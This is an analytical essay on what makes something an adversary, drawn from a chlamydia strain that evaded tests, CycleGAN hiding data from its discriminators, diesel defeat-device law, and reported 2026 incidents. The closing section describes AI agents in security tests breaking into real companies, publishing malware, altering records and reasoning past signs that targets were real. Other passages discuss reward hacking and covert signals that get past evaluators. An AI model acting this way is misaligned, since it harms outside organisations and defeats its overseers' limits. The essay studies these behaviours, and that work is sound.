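A test can favor whatever gets past it even if nobody compares scores. In Sweden in the early 2000s, people who tested positive for chlamydia got antibiotics, which ended the infection. Infected people who tested negative usually got no treatment and could go on infecting others. Any strain that the tests missed therefore had an advantage over the strains they detected, and by 2006 one such strain had spread across much of the country.

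### The strain that two tests missed

Laboratories detect *Chlamydia trachomatis* by copying a particular stretch of its DNA until there is enough to measure. If a sample lacks that stretch, the result is negative. In 2006, researchers in Sweden discovered a variant that had lost 377 base pairs (the units of DNA length) from its plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. The lost piece contained the target of two widely used tests, made by Abbott and Roche. The third common test, from Becton Dickinson, used a different part of the plasmid and still detected the variant.

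Different Swedish counties used different tests, which created a natural experiment. In *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) compared the two groups of counties.

| Test used in the county | Positive results, early 2004 | Positive results, early 2006 | Variant's share of cases, 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 6.7% | 20–64% |
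| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7–19% |

The rate of positive results dropped only where laboratories used the tests that missed the variant, and health officials could easily have mistaken this drop for progress against the disease. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that the tests missed about 8,000 infections in 2006.

The comparison between counties is not conclusive on its own, because counties did not choose their tests at random and a new strain is likely to be most common near where it started. In the county of Dalarna, which may have had the variant longest, it made up 64% of cases overall and up to 78% in some localities. But laboratories then changed their tests, and the variant declined. Smid, Althaus and colleagues report in *Rise and fall of the new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis in Sweden* that its share dropped from 30–70% in the Abbott and Roche counties, and from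 5–20% in the others, to around 5% in all of them by 2015.

### Why the share rose, and why it fell

A simplified calculation shows how much a strain can gain when a test misses it. Suppose ordinary infections and those the test misses both cause new infections at rate b and clear up by themselves at rate c. Testing and treatment also end ordinary infections at rate a. Ordinary infections then grow at rate b − c − a, while missed infections grow at rate b − c. The ratio of missed to ordinary infections therefore grows at rate a, however fast chlamydia as a whole is spreading. If a is 1 per year, meaning that treatment alone would end an ordinary infection after a year on average, a variant that starts at 1% of infections reaches 36% after four years.

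Smid and colleagues fitted a much more detailed model to the reported diagnoses, using data on sexual behaviour and each county's population. They estimate that the variant emerged in central Sweden and reached 1% of infections in late 2002 or early 2003. High treatment rates helped it spread because treatment removed its competitors. The variant had no such advantage in counties that used the Becton Dickinson test, and it presumably arrived there through people with partners elsewhere.

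Repairing the tests does not explain the decline, because it only removes the variant's advantage. In the simplified calculation, both kinds of infection would now end at the rate c + a, and a variant that had reached 50% would stay at 50%. For its share to fall, the variant must be worse than its competitors in some way. Smid and colleagues found that the decline was consistent with a variant that was about 5% less transmissible, or one whose infections were about 17% shorter. The decline counts against the opposite possibility, raised by Herrmann and colleagues in 2008, that the variant also had some advantage unrelated to the tests. They had suggested this because its share in Dalarna was unusually high even for the common genotype it belongs to.

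### An accident with a function

The tests did not cause the deletion, since mutations occur whether or not they are useful. The deletion probably happened once, in a bacterium whose descendants spread too recently to have diverged much. Herrmann and colleagues compared six genetic regions in 48 samples of the variant from four Swedish counties and from Norway, Ireland and France. In five regions, all 48 samples were identical. In the sixth, 46 were identical, and the other two, which came from sexual partners, differed from the rest by a single DNA letter.

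The deletion arose by chance, and in the first bacterium that had it, it had no selected-effect function, because it had not yet been selected for what it did. By 2006 selection had made it common, with many thousands of copies, because earlier copies had produced negative results and escaped treatment. The variant fits the functional definition of an adversary better than any earlier example, since no programmer, researcher or company had to choose it. It fits neither of the other definitions, because bacteria do not aim to defeat laboratories and no process searched for the strain that would do Swedish patients the most harm.

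A trait can also spread alongside a useful one without contributing anything. *Co-evolution of genomes and plasmids within Chlamydia trachomatis* reports that the variant's plasmid has a second change, a duplication of 44 base pairs. The duplication spread with the deletion, but the deletion alone removed the target of the tests. Unless the duplication helped in some other way, it became common without serving a function.

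### Deception without intention

Philosophers who want to say that a firefly or an orchid can deceive have a similar problem, because their theories have to exclude mistakes without requiring an intention. A tufted capuchin monkey may give a false predator alarm to distract dominant monkeys from food, or because it has mistaken something harmless for a predator. Both calls mislead the group. Artiga and Paternotte exclude the mistaken alarm because misinforming is not its function, since monkeys have the call because of the many times it was accurate. Their definition also covers withholding information, and it requires the deception to succeed.

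Artiga and Paternotte leave open how to define misinformation, but they describe one measure, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The information that a signal m carries about a state q is

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q given m) / P(q)),

and a signal misinforms if it makes the actual state less probable. Suppose 10% of the people who take a chlamydia test are infected, half of them with the variant, and the test makes no other mistakes. A negative result then lowers the probability of infection from 10% to about 5.3%. For someone who carries the variant, that is −0.93 bits of information about their true condition. A doctor who had not heard of the variant would be even further off, taking the probability to be 0.

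Some critics doubt that deceptive traits last long enough to acquire functions, because victims evolve to detect them. Artiga and Paternotte reply that only the recent past matters. A trait has a function if one of its effects explains why it has lasted in recent generations, even if the trait never becomes universal and later disappears. On this view, a few years were enough for the deletion to acquire a function, and it had probably lost that function by 2015, long after the tests became able to detect the variant.

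The trait must still have spread because of its effects. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal. They call this a collective error, because the misuse did not spread through its effects. Similarly, a manufacturer could switch to a test for a target that a tenth of all strains already happened to lack. Those strains would pass the new test immediately, but they would not yet have spread because of it.

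Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, defend the functional theory, which Krstić also holds, against objections from Birch and from Fallis and Lewis. Krstić applies the theory to people and argues that someone who intends only the benefit can still deceive, if the function of their action is to mislead others. The critics exclude accidents differently. Fallis and Lewis hold that a misleading signal is not accidental if sending it systematically benefits the sender. Birch holds that deception is part of a strategy that exploits a habit which normally serves the victim well. The theories differ on the chlamydia variant. The bacterium benefits, and doctors are usually right not to treat people who test negative, but both rival theories require a signal, and the only signal here, the negative result, comes from the laboratory.

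In reply, Artiga and Paternotte refine their theory by treating deception as a form of mimicry, which need not involve a signal. A stick insect's shape partly copies a twig, and its function is to produce in a predator the same state a twig would, but with false content. The variant, like an uninfected sample, lacks the target, but it is unclear whether a shared absence counts as copying. Artiga and Paternotte leave a similar case, transparent animals, undecided. The functional definition of an adversary avoids this question because it does not require resemblance.

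### A photograph inside a map

In 2017 a neural network passed its training tests in a way that its users did not expect. CycleGAN, which other researchers had published earlier that year, learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.)

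CycleGAN trains two networks together. F turns a photograph x into a map, and G turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks, the discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G score badly when the discriminators succeed. F and G must also minimize the cycle loss,

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

which measures how much an image changes on a round trip through both networks. The designers hoped that this would make F draw maps whose visible features corresponded to those of the photograph.

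One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. That area looked solid grey in the generated map, yet G reproduced every dot when it reconstructed the photograph. Many different photographs fit the same map, so G could not have worked out the dots from anything visible. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of generated maps, they found fine variation in areas that had looked empty.

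They then measured how fragile this signal was by adding random noise z to the maps of 50 photographs and calculating the average change in the reconstruction,

‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖.

The change was already near its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did almost no damage. G therefore got most of its information from tiny differences between nearby pixels, and little from the roads and buildings that people see.

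Such small differences can carry a lot of information. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. If each value could go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, the pattern of changes could store about 39 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

Chu and colleagues also edited a tree into a grass field at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a reconstruction with both trees and no unexpected artifacts, so the changes acted almost independently within one image. However, adding one of the changes to an entirely different map did not always produce a tree.

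### Satisfying one evaluator and getting past another

The cycle loss measures only how well G rebuilds the photograph, and G did rebuild it. Chu and colleagues write that the model learned to "cheat", but it did not fake anything that this loss measures. The discriminators were meant to reject maps that differed from real ones, but they accepted generated maps containing a signal that real maps lack.

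The map therefore seems to contain the details for one reason and keep them faint for another. F put the details into the map because this lowered the cycle loss, and kept them faint because the discriminators would have penalized anything they could detect. There would have been no reason to include the details without the cycle loss, or to keep them faint without the discriminators. Chu and colleagues did not retrain the networks to check this, but it follows naturally from the objective. If this is right, the signal satisfied the cycle loss and its faintness got it past the discriminators, much as the deletion got the variant past two tests.

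Neither of CycleGAN's maps, F and G, contained any concept of a discriminator. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse in AI systems. A system hacks reward when it gets a high reward for doing something its designers did not intend. It seeks reward when it reasons about what would get a high reward and acts on the answer. A model that considers faking a passed test, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. CycleGAN hacked reward without seeking it, so it was not an adversary under the intentional definition. The maps do fit the functional definition if their true value is a correspondence that people can see and use.

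Under the game-theoretic definition, F and the discriminator that judges its maps are opponents, because F trains to cause the errors that the discriminator trains to reduce. F and G cooperate, although their training resembles an attack on G. Chu and colleagues showed that gradient descent could make a barely visible change to almost any map so that G would turn it into a photograph of their choice. They point out that training does something very similar, because it adjusts F until its maps make G produce particular photographs. But training also adjusts G, and the changes needed to control G became smaller as training went on. G became easier to attack because both networks scored better that way, and an outsider could later exploit this weakness.

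### One network and no rivals

The comparison with the bacterium assumes that gradient descent is a kind of selection, which is open to a serious objection. In Sweden, competing strains caused thousands of infections. Chu and colleagues trained only one pair of networks, F and G, whose weights changed a little at every step. The networks didn't reproduce, and there was no rival pair that lacked the faint signal and died out.

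In the philosopher Justin Garson's theory, a thing can have a function without reproducing. Its function is whatever it did in the past that helped it reproduce or persist better than others in its population. He defines a population as a group whose members affect one another's chances of reproducing or persisting. Connections between brain cells, for example, do not have offspring, but some last while their neighbours disappear.

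The weights inside a single network can meet this last condition. Suppose a network outputs 3w₁ + w₂ and is trained to output 1, with both weights starting at 0. The gradient for w₁ is always three times the gradient for w₂, so training ends with w₁ at 0.3 and w₂ at 0.1, and w₁ supplies 90% of the output. Without w₁, w₂ would have grown to 1. This is a form of competition, because w₁ grows faster and removes most of the error that would otherwise have made w₂ grow.

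The fit is still imperfect. The slower weight did not disappear, and in a large network a useful pattern may be spread over thousands of weights that also serve other purposes, so it is hard to say what the members of the population are. Someone who insists on Millikan's requirement of copying can reasonably deny that the faint signal had a proper function. But the functional definition of an adversary depends only on why a system persists, and the score guides every step of training. Later steps would tend to reverse a change that made the score worse, so the signal persisted partly because of its effect on the score.

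### Answers as a population

For language models there is a more natural population, the answers a model might give. Policy gradient and other kinds of reinforcement learning change the probabilities of answers much as selection changes the frequencies of strains. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average level of a trait then changes according to an equation that George Price published in 1970 for biological evolution:

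ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs).

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, T is its average over all answers, and ω is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The first term is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if training favours answers with more of the trait. The second term covers changes in s itself, and is zero for a trait such as agreeing with the user, since the same answer to the same prompt always agrees to the same degree.

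Suppose 20% of a model's answers follow a hint from the user. One training step multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 1.2 and that of every other answer by 0.95. The covariance between following the hint and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2, or 0.04, and the share of answers that follow the hint rises to 24%.

The equation would hold even if each step changed the probabilities at random, so its accuracy does not show that training resembles evolution. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism, not a way to forecast. Reinforcement learning is selective because ω depends on reward.

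The main experiment gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with four options and a hint from a user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no hints, the model ended up ignoring the hints in the test. With four options, following a hint that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward on average than guessing.

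Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking because the reward was not explicitly based on hints. But following a good hint is a way to get the answer right, so the trait itself led to reward. Their simulation is a clearer example of hitchhiking. They gave each of 8,192 prompt-and-answer pairs a hidden quality, which alone determined the chance of reward, and a trait that was more common among the better answers. The trait spread, and when they made it more common among the worse answers, it declined. Like the duplication in the bacterium's plasmid, it spread because it accompanied something else that was selected. Similarly, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, floppy ears also appeared within a few generations.

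Which traits benefit also depends on how varied the training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward seeking. Variety also helps reward seeking in the toy model in *Physics of RL*. The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate, but with enough variety it can dominate even if it starts out very rare.

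An invented example shows why. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, and each step that rewards a trait multiplies its odds by 1.01. With a single environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of seeking reward are both rewarded in all 1,000 steps, so whichever started out more common stays more common. With 100 environments, each trick is rewarded in only 10 steps, and its odds rise by about 10%. The general habit is still rewarded in all 1,000, so its odds rise about 21,000-fold, which could take it from 1 to 10,000 to about 2 to 1.

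### Changing the evaluator, or changing the trait

Fixing a test to see whether a trait fades can give a misleading answer about whether the trait spread because it passed the test. The chlamydia variant did fade after the tests improved, but only because it had a handicap. If it had been as transmissible and long-lasting as other strains, it might have stayed common for years, even though the old tests had caused its spread.

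The same can happen in training. If a model has learned to follow hints that were right 90% of the time and its developers stop including hints, the habit may remain because nothing selects against it. Switching to hints that are right 10% of the time would be more informative, because following them would lower the model's reward. But training also needs some answers that ignore the hint. If every answer follows it, s is the same for all of them, and the covariance in Price's equation is zero. If one answer in 100 ignores it, only about 8% of groups of eight answers to the same question will contain such an answer, so the habit may take a long time to decline.

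For CycleGAN, Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the maps' three colour channels, where F could store the details openly. If the faint signal then disappeared from the colours, that would be good evidence that it had been there to lower the cycle loss. Alternatively, compressing every map as a JPEG during training would make the existing signal useless, but F might learn a coarser one that survives compression, just as a new mutation could defeat an improved chlamydia test.

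A trait that fades may have been only a hitchhiker. When the variant became rare, the duplication in its plasmid became rare too, although it had probably done nothing to hide the bacterium. To rule this out, researchers can leave the evaluator alone and change the trait. Soubki and colleagues describe how Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some male widowbirds and glued extra feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more success in mating. Soubki and colleagues use these tails to illustrate hitchhiking, but the experiment suggests that length itself affected the choices of the females, who were the evaluators. Chu and colleagues also changed the trait, using noise that wiped out the faint signal but left the visible map almost unchanged. The reconstruction failed, so the signal itself had been keeping the cycle loss low, not some other feature of the map that accompanied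 it.

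## Emissions law and the car that recognizes its test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to get past a test, but nobody designed the chlamydia variant or CycleGAN's faint signal to do so. Engineers' intent is often hard to prove, so the rules against "defeat devices" in cars mostly describe what a car does, although courts disagree about how much its maker's purpose matters.

### The Volkswagen software

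A new diesel model must pass an emissions test before its maker can sell it. In the European test of the time, the car drove about 11 kilometres on rollers in a laboratory, always following the same sequence of speeds. The test measured several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage health. Exhaust gas recirculation can reduce NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine. This lowers the combustion temperature, but the engine usually burns more fuel.

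The test was so uniform that software could recognize it. According to the court's summary of *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft*, a 2020 case brought by English car owners, the engine ran in Mode 1 during the test, with recirculation on. Once the software detected that the test was over, it switched the engine to Mode 2, which turned recirculation off or far down.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. It said that about 482,000 cars in the United States had the software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx on the road. Volkswagen admitted installing such software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. By July 2026 it had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

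The criminal charges depended on intent. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and the court imposed a penalty of $2.8 billion. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so a prosecutor has to show what people knew and planned, whereas the definition of a defeat device does not mention knowledge or plans.

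### What the two definitions require

The US definition is in *§ 86.1803-01 Definitions* of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the European one is in Article 3(10) of EU Regulation 715/2007. The research organization ICCT (2016) points out that their wording is nearly identical, but the US text first defines an "auxiliary emission control device" and then specifies when such a device counts as a defeat device. The EU text combines the two steps and puts the exceptions in a separate article.

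| Element | US regulation | EU regulation | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An "element of design", including software, settings and hardware | An "element of design", with no further definition | Kind of thing |
| Sensing | Senses temperature, speed or any other parameter | Same | Mechanism |
| Purpose | Does so "for the purpose of" changing how any part of the emission controls operates | Same | Design purpose |
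| Result | Makes the emission controls less effective | Same | Effect |
| Conditions | Does so in conditions to be expected in normal use | Same | Effect |
| Exceptions | Conditions substantially covered by the test; protecting the vehicle; starting the engine; some emergency vehicles | Conditions substantially covered by the test; protecting the engine and safe operation; starting the engine | Justification |

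Neither text mentions a guilty mind, but "for the purpose of" is ambiguous. It may refer only to the part's function. On that reading, a temperature sensor that signals when to reduce recirculation has the purpose of changing the emission controls, whatever its designer hoped to gain. Or the phrase may refer to the aim of making the car behave differently in the test than on the road.

Under another section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, the EPA does not have to find out why engineers chose a design. If the EPA designates a design for investigation, the manufacturer must show that the design does not unnecessarily make the emission controls less effective than they are in the test.

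### Europe's highest court looks at the road

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the definition in a French criminal case, C-693/18. According to the law firm Sidley (2021), prosecutors alleged that a carmaker, named only as Company X, had deceived consumers about the essential qualities of its vehicles. Agence Europe's *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal* reports that an investigation found the device reduced NOx by almost 50% during the approval test.

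In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a manufacturer may not install a device that systematically improves the emission controls during approval tests in order to get the car approved. According to its press release, *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-693/18 CLCV e.a* (2020), preventing the engine from ageing or clogging up does not justify such a device. The device is still prohibited if the controls occasionally work just as well on the road because the conditions that trigger them also occur there.

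That device recognized the test, so the ruling did not decide how the law treats a device that does not. *GSMB Invest* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned the software update that Volkswagen supplied to replace the original program. The updated engine used full recirculation only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C and the car was below 1,000 metres. Outside this window, recirculation fell gradually to zero. The dealer who sold the car objected that the engine measured the air entering it, which is about 5 °C warmer than the air outside, so recirculation began to fall only when the outside temperature dropped below 10 °C and reached zero at −5 °C. Even by the dealer's account, a car driven at 5 °C would have had only two-thirds of the full rate.

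The court held that the window was a defeat device. The software sensed temperature and altitude to adjust the emission controls. Temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal in the EU. The judges did not ask whether Volkswagen had chosen the window to match the test. They reasoned that if the window does not match normal driving, a device that ensures compliance only within a window containing the test conditions has the same fault as one that ensures it only during the test.

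The exception for protecting the engine covers only immediate risks of damage or accident that make driving dangerous, and only if no other technical solution was available when the car was approved. A device that operates for most of the year cannot qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

### An English judge brings purpose back

On 10 July 2026, the English High Court decided the main legal questions in claims by about 1.6 million diesel owners against many manufacturers. The owners alleged about 40 kinds of defeat device, none identical to Volkswagen's. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, held that a defeat device must sense the test or its boundary and "objectively" operate with the purpose of making emission controls work better there than on the road. The 2020 ruling bound Cockerill because it came just before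 EU decisions stopped binding English courts, but Cockerill declined to follow the 2022 ruling.

Part of the argument is about the wording of the definition, which requires a part to sense something and make the emission controls behave differently in real life. Cockerill reasons that the only possible comparison is with behaviour in the test, and concludes that the part must sense the test. That conclusion is open to question, because Volkswagen's update made the car behave differently on a cold road than in the laboratory even though it sensed only temperature and altitude.

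The practical argument is stronger. On the owners' reading, a setting that reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment at −10 °C would be a defeat device unless an exception applied, and nearly every diesel car of that generation might contain one. Because using defeat devices can lead to criminal penalties, Cockerill thought it unrealistic that lawmakers had meant to punish such minor adjustments made for no improper purpose.

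Requiring a device to recognize the exact test would have let manufacturers escape by building devices that recognize a slightly wider set of conditions. Cockerill therefore included "boundary devices", whose settings start close to the edge of the test conditions for no good reason. A court can infer the design's purpose from these two signs, even if no engineer admits to it.

The owners proved only two of their main allegations, one against Mercedes and one against Peugeot-Citroën. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), most allegations would also have failed under a broader definition of a defeat device. But under that definition the owners would have proved more defeat devices, including some in cars made by Ford, Renault and Nissan, the three manufacturers the court cleared. The owners' lawyers announced that they would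 seek permission to appeal (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

The trial would have been difficult even if cars were judged only by their effects. Suppose an engine produces 2.5 grams of NOx during the test and its catalyst removes 2 grams. On a hilly road of the same length, the engine produces 10 grams and the catalyst again removes 2. The catalyst removes the same amount per kilometre, but the share it removes falls from 80% to 20%. Some manufacturers argued that removing the same amount per kilometre made a catalyst just as effective. Cockerill rejected this measure and thought the share a better one, but found no workable measure satisfactory, partly because a catalyst's efficiency changes as it warms up.

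### An optimizer that nobody told to cheat

Suppose a manufacturer lets a program choose the recirculation rate at 100 combinations of engine speed and load. With high recirculation, the car emits 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, exactly the legal limit. With low recirculation, it emits 600 but uses 3% less fuel. The program has to minimize fuel use over all 100 combinations while keeping the car's NOx within the limit on the official test, which covers only 12 of those combinations.

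The program selects high recirculation for those 12 combinations and low recirculation for the other 88. If drivers cover 20% of their distance at the 12 clean combinations, the car averages 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 600, or 496 milligrams, more than six times the limit. The engineers see a good fuel figure and a passed test, but nobody knows about the 88 dirty settings, and no line of code refers to the test.

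The table of settings is very probably a defeat device under the US regulation. The term "element of design" expressly includes settings, the engine selects one by sensing speed and load, and the emission controls work less well in normal driving. None of the exceptions applies. The EU court's reading leads to the same result, because the car meets the limit only in conditions that the test covers. The engineers' ignorance makes no difference in either jurisdiction.

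The English test is harder to apply. The manufacturer could say that the only purpose was to save fuel. The owners could reply that saving fuel is a reason to reduce recirculation everywhere, and that only the test explains why the program did not reduce it for those 12 combinations. The table shows both signs of a boundary device, and keeping those 12 clean is its selected function, so a judge who inferred purpose from the design alone could call it a defeat device. But according to the court's summary, there "needs to be an intention" to make the controls behave differently when they sense the test, and nobody had that intention.

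A newer EU regulation covers the case more clearly. Cockerill quotes its definition of a "manipulation device", which includes any element of design that results in a car breaking the rules on the road while appearing to comply in the test. The judgment treats the word "manipulation" as support for requiring a purpose, but this part of the definition mentions only results. But a charge of conspiracy or deliberate deception would fail unless someone discovered the settings and kept quiet about them.

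Nobody in the example is an adversary under the intentional definition, whereas Volkswagen's engineers were. The program fits the game-theoretic definition if the regulator's loss is NOx on the road. A saboteur who wanted the dirtiest car that could still pass would choose the same settings. The match is partly a coincidence, because saving fuel increases NOx at every combination. If there were a third setting that emitted 900 milligrams and wasted fuel, the saboteur would choose it for the 88 combinations and the program would not.

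The table of settings is an adversary under the functional definition because the program kept it for passing a test that missed most driving. If the test covered all 100 combinations, the program would have to choose high recirculation everywhere. Cockerill defends the narrow legal definition on related grounds, arguing that it matters less as the official test comes to resemble ordinary driving. The EU has since added tests on real roads.

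### Judging AI without asking what it intended

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, address a similar gap. Many laws make liability depend on intention, and current AI programs, they argue, do not have intentions as people do. If courts required intention, a company might escape liability by using a program to do something an employee would have been liable for doing. They therefore propose objective standards, which either compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do or treat an actor as having intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

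The liability would fall on the people and companies that design, train or use the program. One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a chatbot that answers a question about someone by inventing a list of crimes. In US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test makes no sense for a chatbot, so Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care, as courts do with a defective product. For the engine, the question would be whether a careful manufacturer would have checked emissions away from the official cycle, and after Volkswagen the answer is almost certainly yes.

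Others are less willing to abandon the concept of intention. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. O'Keefe et al. (2025) would impose legal duties directly on AI agents.

The most serious objection to dropping intent is that people could then be punished for accidents and may avoid useful work that could go wrong. Ayres and Balkin accept this as a reason to require intent from human speakers, but say it does not apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear. However, the people who would be punished are human, and they can be deterred. An engineer who could be prosecuted for any setting that works slightly worse in the cold has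 a reason to leave the engine alone, even when a change would make it safer.

A standard of reasonable care answers much of this objection, because it protects a manufacturer who tested the car properly and still missed a fault. But it doesn't cover a car that pollutes despite everyone's care, which is just as harmful to the people who breathe its exhaust. Lawmakers can fix this by attaching different consequences to different findings. A regulator could order a repair whenever a car is clean only in the test, make the manufacturer pay if it was careless, and reserve prison for people who knew about the fault.

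## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

A table of engine settings contains no record of why a program chose it. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators have more to go on when they ask whether a system had a hostile aim. In 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. (An AI agent here is a language model that carries out a task by running commands and reading the results.)

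### What the models were told

The best-documented cases involve Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July. In September, it added a fourth and published a detailed assessment. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice machine and find secret information, called the flag. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

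| Model | What it did outside the exercise | What it wrote about the target | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Mostly that it was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target went offline | That it belonged to a replica of the internet | It recognized a real company's name |
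| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied and changed user records at a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | That it was real but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after trying and failing to quit | That it was part of the exercise | It reached its limit on text |

An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

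### From operational failure to recklessness

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It also found that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by being willing to risk harm to complete a task.

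Mythos 5 provided the clearest evidence of bias. The investigators showed fresh copies of the model the results that its commands had returned during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described its evidence as coming from real systems in only three places, about 1% of its actions.

The investigators then replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, changing what it saw. With stronger signs of a real network, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned that route only when the output included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

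Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder to attack only the named systems, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

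Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of the four cases, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the investigators described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests that it sometimes held back doubts, though Anthropic considers the effect small. Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has studied the fourth case less closely than the others. It has given METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

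### Is it an agent, and what is it after?

The intentional definition requires an agent that aims to harm or defeat someone. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for whether a system is an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater has been rewired to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects. The finished policy generally doesn't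 count as one, because its rules are fixed.

By this standard, many search processes are agents. If the grader in the mathematics exercise had stopped giving points for repeated lines, best-of-n would have returned a different answer. So being an agent in this sense is not nearly enough to make something an adversary under the intentional definition.

A language model's weights are fixed after training, but it can still respond to what it reads. In one experiment, investigators replayed the internal research model's run from the point where its target went offline, this time telling the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It quit within four turns every time. The model's behavior changed when the consequences of quitting changed, so it passes the test without any retraining.

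*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice. To check this, we suppose the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did. If some alternative would then have been at least as good for the agent, the outcome was part of its reason for acting.

Suppose an agent can break into a server or stop. Breaking in takes 1 point of effort, gets the agent the flag and damages a company. A flag seeker values only the flag, at 10 points, and a vandal values only the damage, also at 10.

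| | Flag seeker breaks in | Flag seeker stops | Vandal breaks in | Vandal stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Flag guaranteed | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Damage guaranteed | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The flag seeker breaks in to get the flag and causes damage as a side effect, while the vandal breaks in to cause the damage. Both break in when neither outcome is guaranteed, so observers cannot tell them apart by watching a single break-in. Only the flag seeker stops if the flag is guaranteed, and only the vandal stops if the damage is guaranteed.

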